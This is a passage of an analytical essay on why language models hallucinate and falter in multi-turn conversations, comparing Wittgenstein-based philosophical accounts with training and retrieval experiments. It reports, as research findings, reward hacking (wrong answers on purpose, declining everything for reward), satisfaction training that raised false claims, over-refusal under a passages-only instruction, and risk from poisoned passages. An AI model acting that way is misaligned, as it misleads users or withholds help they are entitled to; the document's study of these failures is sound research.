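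Models seem to defend their own mistakes in some cases and give up correct answers in others. A theory that they tend toward smooth replies can explain either result afterwards, because agreeing with the user and staying consistent can both make a conversation run smoothly. To be informative, the theory would have to predict which will happen. The association account suggests that a model should usually give the answer with more support in the preceding text, whether the user or the model wrote that text.

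### Keeping track of what has been denied

Bottazzi Grifoni and Ferrario (2025) offer a philosophical account of such failures in *The bewitching AI*. Following Wittgenstein's later work, they treat understanding as something people show in what they do together rather than as a hidden mental state. On this view, communication depends on people agreeing in their judgments as well as their definitions. Two people measuring a table, for instance, have to agree on what a centimetre is and also get roughly the same result.

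Bottazzi Grifoni and Ferrario argue that regular use of language isn't enough for this. The participants also need constancy, which means keeping the same reference points throughout the conversation. If someone says that a meeting is not on Tuesday, later remarks have to be consistent with that. They claim that language models lack the constancy needed to keep track of negations and contradictions. In the Holt example, the missing catalogue entry should have put the book's existence in doubt, but the chatbot kept treating the book as real.

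According to this account, users supply the understanding that the model lacks. They follow familiar language games out of habit, and in stereotyped situations they assume "understanding until proven otherwise". The account calls the resulting illusion a bewitchment. Fenoglio objects that approaches based only on Wittgenstein diagnose the machine's limits without explaining what happens on the human side. The objection seems a little unfair to this account, since the users' assumption is central to its argument.

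The results on piecemeal instructions are relevant to the claim about constancy but don't test it directly. The models' best runs were only moderately worse than with complete instructions, so the models could often combine information from several messages. This is evidence that they don't completely lack constancy. Bottazzi Grifoni and Ferrario could reply that constancy requires reliability, and that a colleague who remembers the new date of a meeting only some of the time isn't keeping track of it. The large gap between the best and worst runs would support that reply.

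But the users in that experiment mostly added information rather than retracting it. HalluHard tests newer models, from around the end of 2025, but its conversations have only three turns and don't include retractions either. A direct test would have the user state a fact, withdraw it some turns later and then ask a question that depends on it. The researcher could vary the number of turns in between and compare the results with conversations in which the user never stated the withdrawn fact. Without such a test on current models, the claim that they can't track negation is too strong.

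People who correct a chatbot in 18 per cent of their turns aren't following it blindly, but they can only correct what they notice. A programmer who wanted JavaScript will see that the reply is in Python, while someone who has never heard of "Salt and Harbour" has no reason to doubt the title. Assuming that the model has understood is therefore riskiest when users ask about things they don't know.

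Bottazzi Grifoni and Ferrario also expect the illusion to deepen as models get better at imitating ordinary interaction, and HalluHard gives this some support. On research questions, web search reduced Opus 4.5's hallucination rate from 84 to 30 per cent, but the share of hallucinations that came with a correct reference rose from about 54 to 76 per cent. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, that share rose from about 63 to 88 per cent. (These shares are calculated from the published rates.) A user who checks only that the source exists will miss most of these errors. She will also encounter fewer errors overall, so the illusion may be harder to see through but cause less harm.

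### Telling a bias towards answering from loss of context

A chatbot may give a bad answer late in a conversation because it is biased towards answering, or because earlier messages no longer influence its output enough. Laban and colleagues found signs of the second problem in a task where the user supplied new documents at every turn. In the summaries models wrote at the eighth turn, 20 per cent of the citations were to documents from that turn, while 8 per cent were to documents from the second or third turn.

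They also tried repeating the user's information. In one version, a final message restated everything. In another, every message restated everything given so far. The table shows average scores on four tasks.

| How the model received the information | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Piece by piece | 50.4 | 59.1 |
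| Piece by piece, with everything restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Piece by piece, with earlier pieces restated every time | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Restating everything at the end of the conversation recovered about half of the performance the models had lost. Better access to the information may explain some of this gain, but the extra message also gave the model another attempt, and a conversation counted as a success as soon as one attempt was right.

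Although the final message contained all the information, the models still scored 14 to 18 points lower than when they received the same information in a single message. The main difference was the earlier conversation, which included the models' own wrong attempts, so forgetting what the user wrote can't easily explain the whole drop. This also supports the researchers' advice that users whose conversation has gone wrong should collect all the requirements in one message and start a new conversation.

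A long conversation doesn't by itself make a model's answers worse. When a user gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a German document to translate two sentences at a time, they did about as well as when they received it all at once. They could translate each portion without changing the earlier ones, so answering early didn't hurt the translation.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the drop in performance comes from a gap between what the user intends and how the model interprets it, rather than a lack of ability. They report that a method based on this idea significantly reduces the drop in a range of models. On this view, a model that answers an incomplete request may be making a reasonable guess about what people usually want. Nobody told the models in the original experiment that more information was coming, so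 an early attempt wasn't necessarily a mistake.

To tell the explanations apart, a researcher could take conversations in which the user has left out a necessary fact, stop each one just before the model's next reply, and continue it in several ways. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it alone causes the errors.

| Change to the conversation | Loss of context | Reliance on earlier wrong answers | General bias towards answering |
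|---|---|---|---|
| Restate everything the user has written | Fewer errors | Little change | Little change |
| Replace the model's earlier answers with neutral text of the same length | Little change | Fewer errors | Little change |
| Explain that a question costs nothing and a wrong answer loses points | Little change | Little change | Fewer errors |

The researcher should also copy each conversation and ask the model in the copy to list what the user has and hasn't specified. If the list is wrong, the model has probably lost the context. If the model lists the missing fact as unspecified but invents it in the original conversation, loss of context can't be the reason. Like the snowballing study, this compares what a model writes in an answer with what it can recognise when asked separately.

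None of these changes isolates the claim about language games, because a general bias could be just as strong in the first reply as in the tenth. A test of that claim would use two versions of a conversation that end with the same incomplete request. In one, the earlier turns would contain only correct answers to clear, unrelated questions, so the model has no mistake to defend and nothing relevant to forget. In the other, they would contain the same number of useful clarifying questions from the model. If the model asks for the missing fact less often after the answers than it does in a new conversation, and more often after the questions, the earlier exchange has changed which kind of reply it tends to give.

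## Whether hallucinations come from a lack of criteria for correctness

Bottazzi Grifoni and Ferrario blame failed conversations on a model's inability to keep its reference points constant. Other philosophers argue that a model hallucinates because nothing in the process that writes its answer distinguishes being right from seeming right. If so, hallucination has a stable cause that is present whenever a model writes, even in a single reply.

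### Being right and seeming right

Wittgenstein's argument in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) starts with a teacher who tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil does so correctly up to 1,000, but then writes 1,004 and 1,008. When the teacher objects, the pupil insists that he is going on in the same way. His earlier answers fit both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that", so they can't show which rule he was following.

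A formula in the pupil's mind wouldn't determine which answer is correct, because he could misapply the formula too. For Wittgenstein, 1,004 is wrong because adding is an established practice in which people train one another, compare results and correct mistakes. That practice doesn't depend on what the pupil thinks, so he can think he is following the rule and still be wrong.

Wittgenstein then considers a case with no shared practice. A man writes "S" in his diary whenever he has a certain sensation that nobody else can check. If he writes "S" because a sensation seems the same as before, but he has misremembered the earlier one, nothing could reveal the mistake. Whatever seems right to him will therefore count as right. Wittgenstein concludes that it makes no sense to speak of "right" here, and that "S" has no meaning.

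Fenoglio bases an account of hallucination partly on these passages. A machine can produce correct sums without following the rule of addition in Wittgenstein's sense, because it takes no part in the practice of justifying and correcting them. Fenoglio also draws on the philosopher Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, which holds that no fact about an isolated individual determines what counts as applying a rule correctly.

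### Two claims about models

The claim that models lack a criterion of correctness can mean two things. The engineering claim is that the training objective doesn't test whether statements are true, which would stop being the case if a developer added such a test. The philosophical claim is that a model, however it is trained, can't make a mistake in the sense that a pupil can, because it doesn't participate in the practices where standards apply.

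The engineering claim is accurate for pretraining, which rewards a model for predicting common false sentences just as it does for common true ones. It is less accurate for later stages. Training for reasoning tests truth by checking answers against a key, although it usually doesn't reward declining to answer. Human ratings test truth only to the extent that raters notice falsehoods.

If hallucinations come from the lack of a test for correctness, adding one should reduce them. The philosophical claim does not imply this, because it would place a model outside the practice however often the model was wrong.

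### Standards that only the reader applies

Fenoglio defends the philosophical claim by combining Wittgenstein with Robert Brandom's theory of assertion. In Brandom's theory, a speaker who asserts something takes on a commitment that others can challenge, and speakers keep track of one another's commitments. When a person uses a chatbot, only the person keeps track of commitments. Fenoglio describes this asymmetry with three conditions: only the reader enforces standards of correctness, only people are accountable, and an output has no standing until somebody takes it up.

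On this account, a hallucination is a mismatch between a text and its reader's expectations. The reader expects factual claims to have grounds, but the statistical process that produced the text does not guarantee any. Fenoglio considers "hallucination" a misnomer because the model has no commitments that could fail to match reality. The reader's competence therefore matters a great deal. An experienced programmer is more likely than a novice to notice a fault in the same model-generated code.

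The account is sensible about responsibility, since a lawyer who submits a chatbot's invented case to a court should answer for it. It is much weaker as an explanation of error. A model that gives a correct birthday also makes no commitment and offers no guarantee, so the mismatch can't explain why one answer is true and another false.

Fenoglio also infers that better training alone can't fully eliminate hallucinations, but this doesn't follow from the three conditions. A pocket calculator has no commitments and nobody holds it accountable, yet its sums are almost always right. Fenoglio grants that flight controllers can likewise be extremely reliable without being agents in the relevant sense. A system outside the practice can therefore have any error rate.

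An experiment couldn't refute the philosophical claim either. Fenoglio writes that no behavioural evidence could show that a system had joined the practice, because joining depends on a system's position among people rather than its abilities. This is consistent, but it means the claim can't be used to predict how often a model will be wrong or on which questions.

Ariso and Bannister (2025), in *'AI lost the prompt!'*, use Wittgenstein differently, to divide false answers into errors and what he called irregularities. An irregularity violates certainties that people have to share for their words to make sense, so a user can't understand it at all. Suppose the invented poet Mary Holt published her only book in 1931. A chatbot that dates the book to 1932 has made an error. If it writes that she published the book twenty years before she was born, the answer is an irregularity, because a reader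 wouldn't know what to make of it.

The distinction between baffling answers and ordinary errors is about how people can understand a false answer, not whether the answer is random or systematic. Some chatbots counted seven Ds in DEEPSEEK. A user may find that baffling because hardly anyone who can read would make the same mistake, but the way models divide words into tokens is a plausible stable cause. False birthdays and invented package names are ordinary errors that a badly informed person could make, which is partly why readers miss them. Ariso and Bannister suggest that the most trustworthy systems may be those that recognise the limits of their knowledge rather than those whose output seems perfect.

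### Indifference to truth and missing propositions

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) that the word "hallucination" wrongly suggests that the program perceives the world and sometimes misperceives it. They prefer "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense. For Frankfurt, a liar pays attention to the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true. Hicks, Humphries and Slater call speech without concern for truth soft bullshit. Hard bullshit also involves an attempt to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. They argue that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, even when it is true, because the same process produces its true and false statements. Whether it is also hard bullshit, they argue, depends on whether the program can have intentions.

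*Language Without Propositions* (2026) accepts the comparison between language models and bullshitters, but argues that a human bullshitter understands the standard of truth and could choose to meet it, while a model has no concept of truth to disregard. The paper attributes this to the architecture. A model represents meaning at the level of tokens, but only a whole proposition, such as "Paris is the capital of France", can be true or false.

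The paper calls this the truth representation problem and separates it from the truth source problem, which is that neither the training text nor the user's prompt reliably marks which statements are true. Solving the source problem alone would not be enough, because a model trained only on true sentences could still combine their parts into a false one. The paper proposes representing simple propositions directly in the basic lists of numbers the model uses to compute.

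In Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, training on user satisfaction weakened the link between the assistant's claims and its own probability estimates, so some link must have existed before. That is hard to reconcile with complete indifference to truth. Indifference seems to come in degrees, and developers can increase or reduce it.

The evidence on whether language models lack criteria for correctness is mixed. Some models have internal signs that they lack a fact, but classifiers trained to detect truth on one subject often fail on another, as we would expect if models had no general representation of truth.

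Stored propositions also wouldn't be enough to prevent hallucinations. The memorising program that Kalai and colleagues describe has an exact record of the birthdays in its training data and still gives false dates for other people. A record of facts can be used to detect that a fact is missing, but something else has to stop the program from guessing when it is.

### Why some questions fail more often than others

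When a model gets Einstein's birthday right and an obscure person's wrong, the difference comes from the information available to the process that produces its answers, such as how often each fact appeared in training and whether a more common association competes with it. If the same process produces both true and false answers, its general character can't explain the difference.

A missing check explains why a false answer reaches the reader, but not why the model got it wrong. A newspaper without fact-checkers prints its reporters' mistakes, but the reporters make more mistakes about distant countries than about their own city because they know less about those countries. Many hallucinations seem to happen only when the model lacks the information and nothing stops it from answering anyway.

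The premise that true and false answers arise in the same way is also only partly right. Cheang and colleagues traced some errors to strong associations with the subject, and the premise fits these errors better than others. It fits the others less well because a model's internal state can be used to distinguish them from correct answers with good accuracy.

Calibration is evidence that models are somewhat sensitive to truth. A calibrated base model gives higher probabilities to answers that are more often right, even though nobody labeled its training sentences as true or false. This can happen because writers often agree on facts but make different mistakes.

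A model will repeat mistakes that writers share. *Language Without Propositions* cites research finding that the myth that people use only 10 per cent of their brains is much more frequent in text than the truth. If the myth made up 80 per cent of statements on the subject, a model that fitted this text perfectly would give it a probability of 80 per cent. Kalai and colleagues' theorem measures calibration by comparing a model's output with its training text, so by that measure this model would be perfectly calibrated.

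This indirect sensitivity is evidence that truth has some influence on what a model writes, but it doesn't count against the philosophical claim, because something can depend on the facts without following a rule. For example, a thermometer's reading depends on the temperature, but the thermometer isn't following a rule.

### Whether a reward can supply public criteria

*The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026) argues that programs can have public criteria of correctness without people taking part in each exchange. It describes two programs, called agents, that communicate in their own code. Each agent's partner plays the role that other people play in a shared practice, and the negative reward for a miscommunication supplies the criterion that Wittgenstein required. The agents' common architecture, history and goal serve as what Wittgenstein called a form of life, the shared activity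 that a language is part of.

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, show how agents can learn such a code, although they study self-reference rather than correctness. Their agents start with no language. Each agent observes only its own state but needs to know its partner's to succeed at a shared task. The agents can send each other one of a few signals at a time, and they learn to use these signals because success earns a reward.

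The argument that a reward can be a public criterion is partly convincing. An agent can send its usual signal and still fail because its partner acts wrongly on it, so being right differs from seeming right. The man with the diary had no such external check. Wu and Xiao's agents also learned to detect when the signal echoed back to them differed from the one they had meant to send. But this checks whether a signal arrived intact, not whether it was true, and it worked only because the researchers had provided the echo.

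One objection is that the agents can't dispute the reward. A pupil can ask why 1,004 is wrong, and a community can change its rules, but the experimenter fixes what counts as success for the agents. Fenoglio says that conventions among interacting models are stable patterns that become norms only when people treat them as such. How serious this is depends on what one thinks Wittgenstein required for following a rule. The agents may qualify if regular correction is enough, but not if participants must also be able to give reasons.

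More importantly for hallucination, a reward can be public without rewarding truth. The agents' task requires accurate information about a partner, so rewarding success also rewards accuracy. In the simulated shop, user satisfaction was an equally public criterion, but training on it made false claims far more common, so a reward meant to reduce hallucination has to check accuracy.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

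Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, rewarded a model for stating its confidence accurately as well as for answering correctly. The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Suppose an answer has a 30 per cent chance of being right. If the model states a confidence of 30 per cent, its average reward is 0.09. If it states 100 per cent, the average is −0.4. A reward for correct answers alone would average 0.3 in both cases, so it would not encourage the model to express doubt. In general, the model maximises its average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability $p$ that this answer is right. The average reward is then $p^2$.

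Damani and colleagues show that the choice of penalty matters. With the logarithmic score, whose penalty has no upper limit, the same honest answer would earn about −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0. The model could therefore learn to answer wrongly on purpose.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. In two-thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed. The table shows the results on these questions and the average over six other datasets. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so 0.37 means a gap of 37 percentage points.

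| Training | Accuracy on the training task | Calibration error | Accuracy on other datasets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correct answers and accurate confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The reward for correct answers made calibration worse on other datasets, while the combined reward roughly halved the error. Asking the model rewarded only for correct answers to analyse its uncertainty was a poor substitute, lowering its calibration error on the training task only from 0.37 to 0.34.

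These results support the engineering claim, because adding a test of truth to the reward changed how well the model's stated confidence matched the facts. However, the test didn't make the answers more accurate on the training task, where about 38 per cent were wrong, compared with 37 per cent under the simpler reward. It also gives a model no reason to abstain, since $p^2$ is never below zero. A developer who wants fewer false answers has to withhold those with low stated confidence. This would be unreliable on unfamiliar subjects, where the calibration error of 0.21 is still large.

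### Rewarding answers that sources don't contradict

A reward can also discourage false statements directly. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained two small Qwen3 models on real users' requests for factual information. For each request, they collected up to ten web pages. A larger model then compared the trained model's response with the most relevant passages and gave a reward of 1 if it found no contradiction and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earned the same reward as a correct answer.

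The table shows the results when the larger of the two models, with 8 billion parameters, was given short questions and could decline to answer. PopQA contains factual questions about people and things, and GPQA contains difficult multiple-choice science questions. Some shares are calculated from the published rates.

| Questions | Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Before | 20% | 71% | 8% |
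| PopQA | After | 18% | 27% | 55% |
| GPQA | Before | 49% | 50% | 1% |
| GPQA | After | 44% | 28% | 28% |

On PopQA, the model gave 44 percentage points fewer wrong answers and only about 2 points fewer right ones. When the researchers required an answer to every question, its accuracy barely changed, from 20.2 to 20.6 per cent. The training therefore taught the model few new facts. It mostly taught the model to use information it already had about which answers were likely to be wrong.

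Chen and colleagues also tried a reward without a dedicated check on facts, and the comparison is stronger evidence for the engineering claim than a drop in errors alone would be. When a language model scored the overall quality of each response, the share of false claims in long answers rose from 62 to 65 per cent. With the check for contradictions, it fell to 38 per cent. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30 to about 14, but the number of correct ones stayed close to 9.

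The check is still only a substitute for truth, since an invented detail passes if none of the collected pages mentions the subject. The model could also earn the full reward by declining every question, so training included a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. When this penalty was too weak, the model wrote very short answers with little information. Another reward, based on the share of claims that the sources supported, also reduced errors, but it encouraged vague statements and true but irrelevant ones.

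Other training experiments support the same conclusion. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" can significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, find that reinforcement learning for reasoning makes hallucinations more common, and that checking facts at each reasoning step reduces them. They attribute the increase partly to randomness in the training process, so chance during training can contribute to a tendency that is stable afterward.

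None of these results addresses the philosophical claim. People wrote the answer keys and web pages, and researchers decided that the model should lose its reward for a contradiction. Fenoglio could accept every figure and still reply that the standards are entirely human.

### Adding sources without adding a check

Retrieval supplies missing information by giving a model documents to draw on when it answers. But it doesn't add a test of truth unless something compares the answer with the documents. A retrieved passage might even make a model more likely to answer a question it should decline.

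*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that models declined to answer less often when given retrieved documents. The share of questions they declined fell from 84 to 52 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 100 to 19 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and from 34 to 31 per cent for GPT-4o. Fewer refusals are useful when the documents contain the answer, but these models, which newer ones have since replaced, also often gave false answers when the documents didn't contain enough information.

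Leading models still answered 35 to 62 per cent of questions correctly when the documents were insufficient, so declining all such questions would lose many correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead added a small program that judges whether the documents are sufficient, combines this with the model's own estimate of its confidence, and withholds answers that seem likely to be false. This raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2 to 10 per cent for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. Like the training experiments, this result supports the engineering claim, although the check operates outside the model.

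Measuring how often a model wrongly stops abstaining requires questions that have no answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, put together 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable ones were about the unknown future, contained a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or left out necessary details. Across nine models, search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5 to 68.8 per cent but lowered correct abstention on the unanswerable ones from 54.7 to 47.7 per cent.

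Much of that fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which abstained correctly less than half as often with search as without it. The average for the other eight fell only from about 53 to 50 per cent. For most of these models, search therefore harmed abstention less than it improved accuracy. Models abstained more when the search results included evidence that a question had no answer, which suggests that the content of the documents matters as well as their presence.

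An explicit instruction can have the opposite effect. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model instructed to answer only from the supplied passages. When the passages were true but off topic, the model declined to answer in all 147 runs. Without any passages, and with a different instruction, it answered 83.7 per cent of the questions correctly, so it was withholding many facts it could have given. Even with ordinary retrieved passages, its accuracy was about six points lower than with none. Without passages, for instance, it correctly named the San Francisco 49ers as Colin Kaepernick's team, but it declined to answer when retrieval missed the relevant passage.

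The instruction gave the model a standard, and the model met it in all of those runs. This is relevant to the engineering claim because it shows that a prompt can impose a test that training did not. But the test is agreement with the passages, which is not the same as truth. If someone alters the passages to include a false statement, a model that follows the instruction will tend to repeat it, because it has nothing else to rely on.
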